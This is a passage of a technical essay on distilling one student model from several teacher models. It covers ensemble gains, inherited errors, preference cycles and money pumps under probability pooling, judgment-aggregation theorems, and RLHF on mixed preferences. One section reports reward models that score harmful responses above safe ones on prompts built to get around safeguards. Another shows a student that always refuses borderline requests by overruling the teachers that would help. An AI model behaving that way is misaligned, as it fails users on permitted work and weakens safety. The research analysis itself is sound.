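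In practice, students often keep a large part of the ensemble's gain. Hinton and colleagues' speech-recognition student kept most of it. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) trained sets of ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. With one architecture, a single network classified 76.4% of images correctly on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the ensemble 81.1%, and the student 79.0%. Across six architectures, the student kept between about 40% and 84% of the ensemble's gain.

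Their explanation is that many images contain several features that each identify the class. A network might recognise a car by its wheels, its windows or its headlights. Once it has learned one of these features, it classifies most training images correctly and can memorise the rest, so further training does little to make it learn the other features. Networks with different random seeds learn different features, and their average uses them all. The ensemble's probabilities also reflect an image's resemblance to a second class, and the student has to learn more features to match them.

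Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this can happen in a two-layer network trained on data with this structure. A single network has an error of about 0.5μ, where μ is a constant that depends on the data, while the ensemble and its student each have an error of at most 0.01μ. In their experiments on simpler artificial data without this structure, ensembles gave no clear benefit, so different random seeds are not always enough. The theory also assumes that every feature is evidence for the same correct label, which is not true of competing goals.

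More recent results support the finding that students can benefit from an ensemble. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, trained small networks to recognise sprays of particles, called jets, that come from top quarks. A single teacher mistook one in 541 other jets for top-quark jets, and an ensemble of three training runs mistook one in 589. One student mistook one in 546 after learning from the single teacher and one in 577 after learning from the ensemble. All five students did better with the ensemble, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

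An ensemble can be useful even if it doesn't beat its best member. In *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026), several models worked out the grammatical structure of sentences without seeing correct answers. Their consensus was almost as good as a good member but no better than the best one. Using the consensus still helped because nobody could tell during training which member was best. The student model reproduced the consensus on 90.5% of its training examples in one setting and 99.5% in another.

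A student's outputs can also remain as random as its teacher's. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained 20 small language models on the same answers from one teacher and sampled 20 responses from each. The students' responses varied about as much as the teacher's. In another experiment, training on a single sampled answer per prompt gave students a narrower range of responses than the teacher. The student learns whichever answer the teacher happened to give, so this narrowing doesn't work like a vote. Using five teacher answers per prompt brought the students' responses closer to the correct answers, raising the similarity score from 0.319 to up to 0.365.

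*Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reports that a single student struggles to learn the uncertainty in an ensemble's averaged prediction. Such a student may look more decisive than its teachers without being more accurate.

Sampling is a further obstacle for models that reason before answering. The o4-mini ensemble averaged the answers from up to 32 separate attempts, whereas a student that writes one line of reasoning at a temperature of one draws only one answer at random. Lowering the temperature doesn't fully solve this. Suppose three lines of reasoning, each with probability 0.2, lead to answer A, and one with probability 0.4 leads to answer B. A vote on final answers chooses A by 0.6 to 0.4. But if the four lines start with different tokens, a student that always picks the most probable token answers B.

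### Imperfect copies and inherited mistakes

Even a student with enough capacity may not match its teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled networks into students with the same architecture. On the easy task of recognising handwritten digits, student and teacher agreed on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, agreement was far lower, even with extra training images. A larger student barely helped, and the researchers identified optimisation difficulties as a key reason for the mismatch.

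A student of a single network could do better than its teacher by copying it imperfectly. When the teacher was an ensemble, students that copied it more closely were generally more accurate, but they still did not match it. The accuracy gap between ensemble and student grew as the ensemble got larger.

Later work has found similar mismatches. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, but none fully matched their teachers. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak link between language models' agreement with the teacher and their performance on reasoning tasks. In the jet experiments, distillation still reduced the divergence between student and teacher for all 30 pairs that Agarwal and colleagues tested, by more than half on average.

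The students in those experiments also inherited their teachers' mistakes. In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's errors than the same network trained without a teacher. The difficulty of certain jets can't alone explain this, because when two teachers disagreed about whether to accept a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

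Distillation nevertheless removed more errors than it added. Among the background jets that the strongest teacher correctly rejected, one student wrongly accepted 303 without distillation and 100 with it. These students each had one teacher and also trained on the correct labels. If the same pattern held for an ensemble, the student would inherit mainly the errors that survive averaging, which are those most members share.

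### When the teachers have different goals

All these gains depend on a common standard of success. Zhang and colleagues judge every teacher by the same reward, and measuring error-incoherence requires a correct answer. If teachers have different goals, a student can be better than all of them by one teacher's standard and worse by another's.

Suppose 60 of 100 teachers would refuse a borderline request and 40 would help. A student that copies their average refuses 60% of the time at a temperature of one and always refuses at a temperature near zero. The 40 teachers who would help may not be mistaken, in which case always refusing overrules them without correcting an error.

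Averaging can also make a conflict look settled. If we draw groups of teachers from a population split evenly between two goals, the groups' averages all approach 50–50 as the groups get larger, and the variance between groups falls, as it did with o4-mini. But the stable result is still an even split. Near a temperature of zero, the student picks whichever side is slightly ahead, which may change with the subject or the wording, and with three or more options, majority votes between pairs can even form a preference cycle.

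## Can the student end up with preferences that no teacher had?

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when no voter's preferences do, and so can the preferences of a student that copies its teachers' average probabilities. Suppose Teacher 1 ranks A over B over C, Teacher 2 ranks B over C over A, and Teacher 3 ranks C over A over B. Each teacher assigns a utility of 2 to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. When offered two options, a teacher chooses each with probability proportional to exp(utility), so it picks the one it prefers 73.1% of the time when their utilities differ by 1 and 88.1% of the time when they differ by 2.

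| Choice | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 | Arithmetic pooling | Geometric pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.527 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.527 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.527 | 0.5 |

At a temperature of one, a student that copies the arithmetic pool chooses either option in a pair with nearly equal probability. At a temperature near zero, it almost always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. This is a strict preference cycle, although no teacher's ranking contains one. Economists call the voting version Condorcet's paradox.

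In every row, two teachers favour the first option by one unit of utility and the other teacher opposes it by two. These differences cancel, so geometric pooling leaves each pair at 0.5. Averaging the probabilities instead lets the two mild preferences outweigh the strong one, because the first unit of advantage raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.731 and the second adds only another 0.15.

A student that must give each option a single score also ends at 0.5. To reproduce the arithmetic column, A would have to outscore B, B outscore C and C outscore A, which is impossible. Three equal scores are the best fit, and they raise the student's loss by only about 0.0015 nats per choice.

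Averaging can only create a cycle of limited strength. A fixed ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, and softmax teachers also agree with at most two on average. The three pooled probabilities therefore add up to at most two, an average of two-thirds each. If a student sampled at a temperature of one made each choice in a cycle 90% of the time, averaging such teachers could not explain it.

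### Three losing trades

Suppose the student holds A, its temperature is near zero, and a fee of one cent is too small to change any of its choices. A trader can then run a money pump with three swaps:

1. The student pays a cent to swap A for C.
2. It pays a cent to swap C for B.
3. It pays a cent to swap B for A.

The student then holds A again and has lost three cents. None of the teachers would complete the cycle of swaps at the same temperature, because each would decline to trade away the option it ranks first.

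At a temperature of one, the student accepts all three swaps about 14.6% of the time if it treats each as a separate question, compared with about 6.4% for each teacher and 12.5% for someone flipping a coin. The student is therefore easier to exploit than its teachers, but only slightly easier than someone choosing at random.

The outcome depends on whether the student sees the swaps as separate questions. Suppose it learned from complete conversations, each written by one randomly drawn teacher. Once it has swapped A for C, the conversation is unlikely to be Teacher 1's, so the student gives more weight to the other two teachers. Its probability of choosing B over C falls from 0.527 to 0.448. Near a temperature of zero, this student therefore keeps C and pays only one cent. A trader who started a new conversation for each swap could still collect all three cents.

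### The same problem with beliefs

Votes on connected questions can also contradict one another. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss a court of three judges, which should find a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
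| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Even if every judge is consistent, a majority can accept p, a majority can accept q, and a majority can reject "p and q". List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. They prove that no rule, including majority voting, can treat all members alike and all propositions alike, work for every combination of consistent individual judgments, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments that includes everything it implies.

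Their companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, relates this to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about preferences. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no rule based only on members' rankings can always give a transitive group ranking, respect unanimity, decide each pair from the members' rankings of that pair alone, and avoid a dictator. The theorem doesn't apply to geometric pooling because geometric pooling also uses the strength of each preference.

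Whether a distilled student faces the dilemma depends on temperature. If the judges were teachers, arithmetic pooling would give the student a probability of two-thirds for each of the two claims and one-third for both being true. These degrees of belief are consistent, because two claims can each be likely without being likely to be true together. But at a temperature near zero, the student would give the more probable answer to each question, so it would affirm each claim and deny that both are true.

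A student that reasons before it answers could avoid the contradiction and still reach a conclusion that every teacher rejects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable. Each worker denies a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each claim has a two-to-one majority. If the group votes on each claim and draws its conclusion from the results, it accepts a sacrifice that no member wants.

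A student trained to follow the majority at each step could do this too, if its teachers judge each claim on its merits and ignore the earlier answers. It would write that the danger is serious, the measure works and the loss is bearable, and then recommend the sacrifice, which would clearly be a new disposition. A student that learned from complete arguments would be less likely to do this, because no teacher wrote an argument that accepted all three claims.

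List and Pettit describe several ways to avoid contradictions, each with a drawback. A group can give one member authority, much as routing gives one teacher authority over a subject. It can vote on the premises alone, with the result just described. It can also require a larger majority. With k propositions, accepting only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members support prevents contradictions but leaves some questions unanswered. In the court case, which has three propositions, the group would accept neither premise under this rule.

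### Teachers with different beliefs and different goals

Goals alone are easier to combine. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered individuals who maximise expected utility, and a planner who does the same on their behalf. In the form given by Mongin (1994), if the planner is indifferent whenever all the individuals are, the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant:

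u = Σ_i a_i u_i + b

This theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) drops that assumption. It requires the group's beliefs to depend only on its members' beliefs, and the group's values only on its members' values. It also requires the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option if another would be better for everyone. The only rules that meet these conditions take all the group's beliefs from one member.

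In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) reaches a similar result without pooling beliefs and values separately. Under some technical restrictions, a group that maximises expected utility and meets weak versions of the unanimity condition must have a dictator. Under the strong version, no solution exists. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin notes exceptions to the strong result when individuals have identical probabilities or identical utilities.

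Even small disagreements about probabilities can make it impossible to respect everyone's preferences. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) allows each individual to consider many probability distributions, some more plausible than others. The planner must still ignore at least one individual unless there is a distribution that everyone finds most plausible. The proof assumes that each individual cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves all the others indifferent, which may not hold for teachers trained in similar ways.

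These theorems are relevant to distillation because both pooling rules respect unanimity. If every teacher's probability of choosing f over g is above one half, the probability in the arithmetic and geometric pools is too. A student that copies either pool on every such pair therefore usually can't also maximise expected utility with one set of beliefs and one set of goals.

An example from Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, makes the conflict concrete. Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel, and not fighting is worth 0 to both. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, while the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0. Each expects to win:

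| State of the world | Winner | First man's probability | Second man's probability | Contribution to average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man is stronger | First | 0.85 | 0.15 | +0.425 |
| Second man is stronger | Second | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Second man has a better weapon | Second | 0.10 | 0.70 | +0.10 |

The duel has an expected utility of 0.10 for the first man and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight. Suppose a planner averages their probabilities and, separately, their utilities. The averages are a 50% chance that the first man wins, a utility of 0.5 if he does, and a utility of −2 if the second man wins. The duel's expected utility for the planner is then −0.75, so the planner rejects it even though both men want it.

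A geometric pool of their choices averages their expected utilities, 0.10 and 0.85, to get 0.475, so it would accept the duel. But the last column shows that this agent doesn't assign a single value to the second man's victory. Winning through strength counts against the duel and winning through a better weapon counts in its favour, although neither man cares how the second man wins. The agent still ranks actions by a single number, but nobody could split that number into one set of beliefs about the world and one fixed set of goals.

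The questions in the training data may determine which of these agents distillation produces. If the student copies its teachers' decisions about duels, it should fight. But it may refuse if it instead copies their answers to "who would win?" and "how bad would losing be?" and later uses those answers to decide.

Dietrich also considers what happens if both men learn that the second has no better weapon. If the planner averages their updated probabilities, the duel is worth −0.19. If the planner instead updates the old averages by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the duel is worth about +0.08. The decision depends on whether the evidence arrives before or after the averaging. A student that combined beliefs and values in this way could make a different choice after reading new evidence than it would if it were distilled again from teachers that had read it.

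Dietrich proves that, under weak conditions, a rational group can avoid this problem only by averaging its members' values arithmetically and their beliefs geometrically. Such a group has one set of beliefs and one set of goals, but it still refuses the original duel, so being a single rational agent sometimes requires the group to overrule all of its members.

### Giving more weight to the better predictor

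An agent that tries to satisfy all of its members has a different price to pay. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studied two players who build a machine to act for both of them. They want an efficient policy, meaning that no other policy would be better for both. Critch proved that the machine must evaluate each player's goals using that player's own beliefs. It must also give each player's goals more weight the better that player predicted what the machine would observe:

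weight of player j after observations o = w_j × P_j(o)

Here w_j is player j's starting weight and P_j(o) is the probability that player j gave to those observations, given the machine's actions. If the players have the same beliefs, P_j(o) is equal for both, so their relative weights never change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Critch's example is a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always weights their values equally, it splits the cake and each gets 20. But both would prefer a robot that gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from it. If this second robot sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's, so giving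 her the whole cake maximises the weighted sum.

The policy works like a bet that both players are glad to make. It is fixed in advance, but an observer who saw only the robot's later behaviour would find that the robot's goals depended on what it had seen. Critch also offers a reading in which the robot is unsure which of two packages is correct, each containing a theory of the world and a set of values. On this reading, evidence about the world also changes the robot's values.

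This result describes what an efficient agent would do, and ordinary distillation gives little reason to expect the same behavior. A geometric pool with fixed weights at each decision would split the cake. Arithmetic pooling can shift weight during a text, but towards the teacher more likely to have written the text, which may not be the one that better predicted the evidence. The result also assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and it doesn't require the policy to be fair, since a robot that served only Alice would also be efficient.

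### Models trained on mixed human preferences

Developers already train language models on comparisons from people who disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from those comparisons to score responses, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. The reward model usually assumes the Bradley–Terry formula, which is the softmax formula for two options.

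Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what such a model learns when the data doesn't record who made each comparison. They call this missing information hidden context. They proved that the model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. This ranking can't contain a cycle. In the A, B, C example, every option has a Borda count of 0.5, so the scores no longer show the disagreement.

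Ranking answers by Borda count can give a different order from ranking them by average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college adviser trained on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The grant matters far more to the poorer minority, but comparisons don't record how strongly each student feels. The researchers proved that even unlimited anonymous comparisons are not always enough to recover the ranking by average utility.

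They also tested two conflicting goals. In a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half scored a harmful response above a safe one for 52.4% of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The figure was 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25.1% for one trained on both. The combined model also identified the more helpful response to ordinary prompts 68.2% of the time, close to the helpfulness model's 72.6%. On these averages, the combined model looks like a compromise and shows no sign of a preference that neither of the other two had.

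A reward model can recover some of the conflict if it predicts a range of scores for each response. In the best version, ranking responses by the low end of their ranges cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2%.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They proved that when people with different preferences each follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their combined choices generally don't fit any single Bradley–Terry model. They also found that options that ought to be irrelevant can change the result. In their example, two equally common types of people give three responses utilities of (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). When the third response makes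 up 2% of the sampled alternatives, the trained model prefers the second response to the first. At 4%, with everyone's preferences unchanged, it prefers the first.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose keeping several reward functions, so that for each pair of responses, the share of reward functions that favour one matches the share of people who do. This preserves disagreement, but it can't show which views people hold, because infinitely many mixtures of rankings fit the same shares. For example, if people split evenly on every pair among A, B and C, half might rank them A, B, C and half C, B, A, or half might rank them B, C, A and half A, C, B. So even if a mixture of rankings predicts a distilled student's choices between pairs, those rankings need not be its teachers'.

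A developer who distills known models knows which teacher gave each answer, can ask every teacher about every pair, and can usually read the teachers' probabilities. For softmax teachers, the developer can use those probabilities to recover the differences in utility that anonymous votes hide, and then average them across teachers. This advantage disappears if the developer samples answers from randomly chosen teachers and discards the teacher labels, because the teacher's identity is then hidden context for the student.

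Whether the student's preferences can form a cycle also depends on its design. A standard reward model gives each response one score for a given prompt, which rules out cycles among the responses. A language model receives "A or B?" and "B or C?" as separate prompts, and nothing in its output layer makes the answers consistent.

Language models do produce such cycles when they judge pairs of responses. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare ten answers to each question. Its judgments contained a cycle for 64% of the programming questions and 38% of the mathematics questions. Ten answers form 120 groups of three, so a single mistaken judgment can be enough to create a cycle, and we can infer little from these figures about how often any given three options form one.

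Hu and colleagues combined three small judges and then deleted the weakest set of judgments they could find that would remove all cycles. Across five benchmarks, the selected answers averaged 56.98 with the deletion and 54.87 without it. Their supporting theorem treats each judge as a noisy copy of one correct order, which makes sense for programs that either work or fail. But the A, B, C example has no correct order to recover, so deleting any one of the three preferences would be arbitrary.

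### How likely is a cycle in practice?

A majority cycle needs a particular pattern of disagreement. Each of three teachers can rank three options in six ways, which makes 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce a cycle. Real teachers are unlikely to have random rankings. If they differ mainly in how cautious they are, the options might be a refusal, a partial answer and a full answer. If none of the three teachers ranks the partial answer last, their majority vote can't form a cycle. List and Pettit report a similar result for beliefs. Majority voting gives consistent judgments if an odd number of people can be lined up in a single order so that, for each claim, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it.

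For averaged probabilities, this reassurance is weaker. Suppose a very firm teacher gives A, B and C utilities of 10, 5 and 0, and two milder teachers give them 0, 1 and 2. All three agree that B is in the middle, and a majority vote would simply rank C first, B second and A last. Yet arithmetic pooling gives:

- A over B: 0.510
- B over C: 0.510
- C over A: 0.587

At temperatures near zero, these preferences form a cycle. The firm teacher is almost certain between neighbouring options, so it can hardly become more certain between A and C. The milder teachers are more certain between A and C than between neighbours, and together they outweigh the firm teacher there. If the firm teacher is completely certain, the cycle occurs whenever the two milder teachers, given two neighbouring options, choose the one they prefer between about 63% and 75% of the time. Geometric pooling again produces no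 cycle, though it follows the firm teacher and ranks A first.

Small copying errors can also remove these cycles. In the original example, moving one of the student's probabilities by three percentage points is enough, and students often copy their teachers less accurately than that. The student is more likely to learn the cycle when the teachers' preferences are stronger. If the three original teachers always choose their higher-ranked option, the pooled probabilities rise from 0.527 to 0.667, and a student that scores the three options equally has an extra loss of about 0.057 nats per choice, almost 40 times as much as before.

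A student may also generalise transitively from some pairs to others. Suppose its training includes A against B and B against C, but never C against A. If it has learned to give each option a value, it will choose A over C, and its ranking will match Teacher 1's. If the missing pair is A against B, its ranking will match Teacher 2's, and if the missing pair is B against C, Teacher 3's. The student is coherent in all three cases, but which teacher it resembles depends on which pair is missing from the data.

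This habit is plausible because learning a value for each option is a compact way to answer many comparisons. With 100 options, there are 4,950 pairs but only 100 values to learn. It also fits the finding in *AI Revealed Preferences* that cycles are rarer in more capable models, though those models weren't trained on a panel of teachers whose combined choices form a cycle. A direct test would distil one student on all three pairs and others on only two, then compare their choices at a temperature near zero.

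## Does the student blend its teachers or switch between them?

The student's behaviour also depends on how long each teacher stays in charge during training. Suppose two teachers repeatedly choose between actions x and y. Teacher 1 takes x with probability 0.9 and Teacher 2 with probability 0.1, whatever happened before. A developer could build two training sets from their choices, without recording which teacher acted. For the first set, the developer flips a coin at every step to pick the teacher. For the second, the developer flips a coin only at the start of each episode, and the chosen teacher acts throughout that episode.

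About half of the actions are x in both sets, but in the second set most episodes contain mainly x or mainly y.

### What the ideal imitator does

In the per-step set, earlier actions contain no information about which teacher acts next. The ideal imitator therefore takes x with probability 0.5 at every step, blending the two teachers throughout.

In the per-episode set, the ideal imitator shifts weight towards the teacher more likely to have made the earlier choices, as in arithmetic pooling of whole responses. Each x multiplies the odds of Teacher 1 by nine, and each y divides them by nine:

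| Actions so far | Probability of Teacher 1 | Probability that the student takes x next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| x, x | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| x, y | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y, y | 0.012 | 0.11 |

When this student acts alone, its own actions make up the history. Its first action is random, but if it chooses x, it goes on to behave like Teacher 1 in 90% of episodes. Two actions from the same episode match 82% of the time, and two from different episodes match only half the time. The student is therefore fairly consistent within an episode but not between episodes.

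A student that made a hidden choice of teacher before each episode would produce exactly the same outputs. This is an instance of de Finetti's theorem, which says that any infinite sequence whose probability doesn't depend on the order of its items is equivalent to drawing a hidden distribution once and then drawing every item from it independently. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses the theorem to study trained networks.

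Lowering the temperature can hide the difference between the two students. If Teacher 1 supplied slightly more than half of the data, both students take x at every step when the temperature is near zero. The switching student would still follow Teacher 2 if someone gave it a history full of y, but it would never produce such a history itself.

Small transformers can learn this kind of inference. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one on sequences of coin flips in which the chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8 for the whole sequence. Over 256 predictions, its total loss was 2.293 bits lower than that of a transformer trained on coins of every bias, close to the 2.290 bits expected from Bayesian theory. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on three families of regression problems identified the right family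 after a few examples.

This inference is slow to reverse. After ten x's in a row, the ideal student needs ten y's before it assigns both teachers equal probability again. Feder and Urbanke changed the source of a sequence after 256 tokens, which never happened in training. At token 1,024, their transformer still had an extra loss of 0.350 bits, close to the predicted 0.345. A student trained on episodes with one teacher each would probably also adapt slowly if the teacher changed midway.

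Networks may not learn to switch if the teachers disagree only mildly. According to *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), training trades off how well a strategy fits the data against how complex it is. In the example, using the history can lower the loss by up to 0.37 nats per action. If the teachers instead took x with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, it could lower the loss by at most 0.005 nats, so a simple blend would fit almost as well as switching.

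### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A student can make mistakes if its teachers had information it lacks. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's games correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model plays without being told, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside. It treats its own guess as if the expert had made it, an error Ortega and colleagues call a self-delusion.

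A longer example simulates a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them tends to get stuck on one arm. In one 20-round run, the first arm was the best, but the imitator pulled the third arm 19 times and won five times.

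The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, so each pull multiplies the imitator's odds in favour of that arm by six. If the pull doesn't pay out, the imitator then divides those odds by three, so they still double overall.

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, such as which arm is best. Ordinary prediction uses

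P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(action | θ) × Π P(outcome | θ, action)

The corrected version leaves out the middle factor for actions the model itself chose. The model then learns only from outcomes, so a losing pull lowers its estimate of that arm. In all three simulated runs with this correction, the model ended up pulling mostly the best arm.

The proposed method for training a model this way is "counterfactual teaching". The model acts, the expert then reveals what it would have done in the same position, and the loss compares the model's probabilities with the expert's choice. The episode continues from the model's action. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because a recording doesn't show what would have happened after a different action, and another recording that begins with that action may come from a game with a different hidden fact.

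*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to train the imitator without asking the expert further questions. The method lets the imitator explore the environment and trains a second model to infer the hidden fact from how the environment responds. The paper also explains that the error from the delusion is small when outcomes reveal the hidden fact quickly, because the imitator's own actions then add little, but can be large when most of the evidence comes from the expert's choices.

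In the x-and-y example, the teachers differ only in their goals, and nothing in the environment depends on which of them is acting. The switching student has no false belief about the world, and it reproduces the mix of episodes in its training data exactly. The remedy for delusion would make this student less consistent by turning it into a blending one. If its own actions no longer counted as evidence about which teacher is acting, the odds would stay even and it would take x half the time at every step.

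On-policy distillation resembles counterfactual teaching and should have a similar effect. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two teachers scores an attempt, as in some of Reflection AI's training. The student writes the text, so the text contains no evidence of which teacher was chosen. If training minimises the loss at each token separately, the best student uses the same fixed blend of the two teachers throughout. The blend is geometric or arithmetic, depending on the direction of the divergence. Drawing one teacher per episode therefore produces a student that switches between them only if the teachers write the training text or the input indicates which teacher applies.

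Telling the student which teacher to follow is one way to keep its goals steady without creating false beliefs. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) gives the student a representation of each teacher's "persona" and a separate estimate of which teacher would respond in a given state. A developer could set the persona once per episode or use the same one for every episode.

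### Tests on language models

Ortega and colleagues suggested that language models could delude themselves in conversation, but their only example was an imagined exchange in which a restaurant's chatbot keeps returning to its own mistaken claim about the menu. Later experiments show that a model's earlier outputs affect its later ones, though none of the models tested was known to have learned from disagreeing teachers.

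Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running total over many turns and inserted errors into the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the record had no errors, but they still got worse as errors were added. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to try to complete the task correctly instead of producing a likely continuation of the text, or that the record influenced them less because it left out their earlier reasoning.

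Another test, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of button presses and rewards in which one button appeared many times. The two-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low, while the 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues attribute this tendency to training by imitation and propose reinforcement learning as a remedy.

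The two experiments gave different results on whether larger models avoid the problem, perhaps because Gemma was shown the rewards, whereas nothing in the running-total task marked earlier answers as wrong. Neither experiment shows that a model infers who produced the history, since just repeating a pattern would have the same effect.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues provide better evidence of such inference in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They showed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 question-and-answer pairs written in the style of a particular persona, such as a narcissist, and then asked whether it agreed with a new statement. The persona would agree with half of the statements and disagree with the other half, so the model could not succeed by always giving the same answer. As the number of examples grew, its answers changed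 slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. A Bayesian model of this S-shaped curve predicted the language model's probabilities on held-out data with a correlation of 0.98.

The researchers wrote the examples but presented them in the conversation as the model's own earlier answers. A student distilled from several teachers could plausibly start to follow one teacher in the same way. It might do so more slowly than the ideal imitator, because each additional example affected Llama less than Bayes' rule implies.

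### A course that no teacher would take

Blending can also produce actions that every teacher would avoid. Suppose half of a robot's demonstrations steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). If the robot must output a single number a, and training minimises the squared error,

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)²

the best value is a = 0, which is straight into the obstacle. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) reports this failure in a robot that learned from 100 demonstrations of pushing a block around an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. In *ABC* (2022), an imitator trained on routes to two different corners earned no meaningful reward, even though the demonstrations for each corner were efficient.

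*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested imitators on four navigation tasks with between 2 and 16 valid routes. An imitator with a single fixed output followed an invalid average path on all four and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. Another imitator that learned only one of the grasps succeeded 85% of the time, so ignoring one demonstrator can work much better than averaging both.

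Imitators that can produce several actions reduce the problem but don't always remove it. Many of them turn random noise into an action through a smooth function, so noise values between those for "left" and "right" can produce an action in between. On the two tasks with 16 routes, such imitators covered nearly all the routes but succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time. Datres and colleagues also found that most standard simulated robot benchmarks contain little conflict between demonstrations. Good results on those benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an imitator can handle teachers that disagree.

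Language models are less exposed to this kind of averaging because they give each token its own probability. If one teacher outputs "left" and the other "right", arithmetic pooling gives each an even chance and adds no probability to "straight on". Geometric pooling can favour a middle option, as it did for Y in the earlier three-option example, but only if both teachers give that option substantial probability. If each teacher gives its preferred direction a probability of 0.94, the other direction 0.05 and straight on 0.01, geometric pooling gives straight on only about 2%.

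The problem can return over several steps. Suppose one teacher always steers left, the other always steers right, and a student that blends them picks left or right at random for each of four equal steps. The student ends up back on the centre line 37.5% of the time, which neither teacher ever does. A student that follows one teacher for a whole episode always ends up to one side. *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control* (2023) similarly argues that a robot imitator without memory can do badly when its demonstrations conflict, while one that sees the history can tell the demonstrations apart.

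### Switching by subject, wording or format

Visible cues can also tell a student which teacher to follow. Under routing, the subject of a prompt identifies the teacher before the student has written anything. For an ideal imitator, the cue and the history combine by multiplication:

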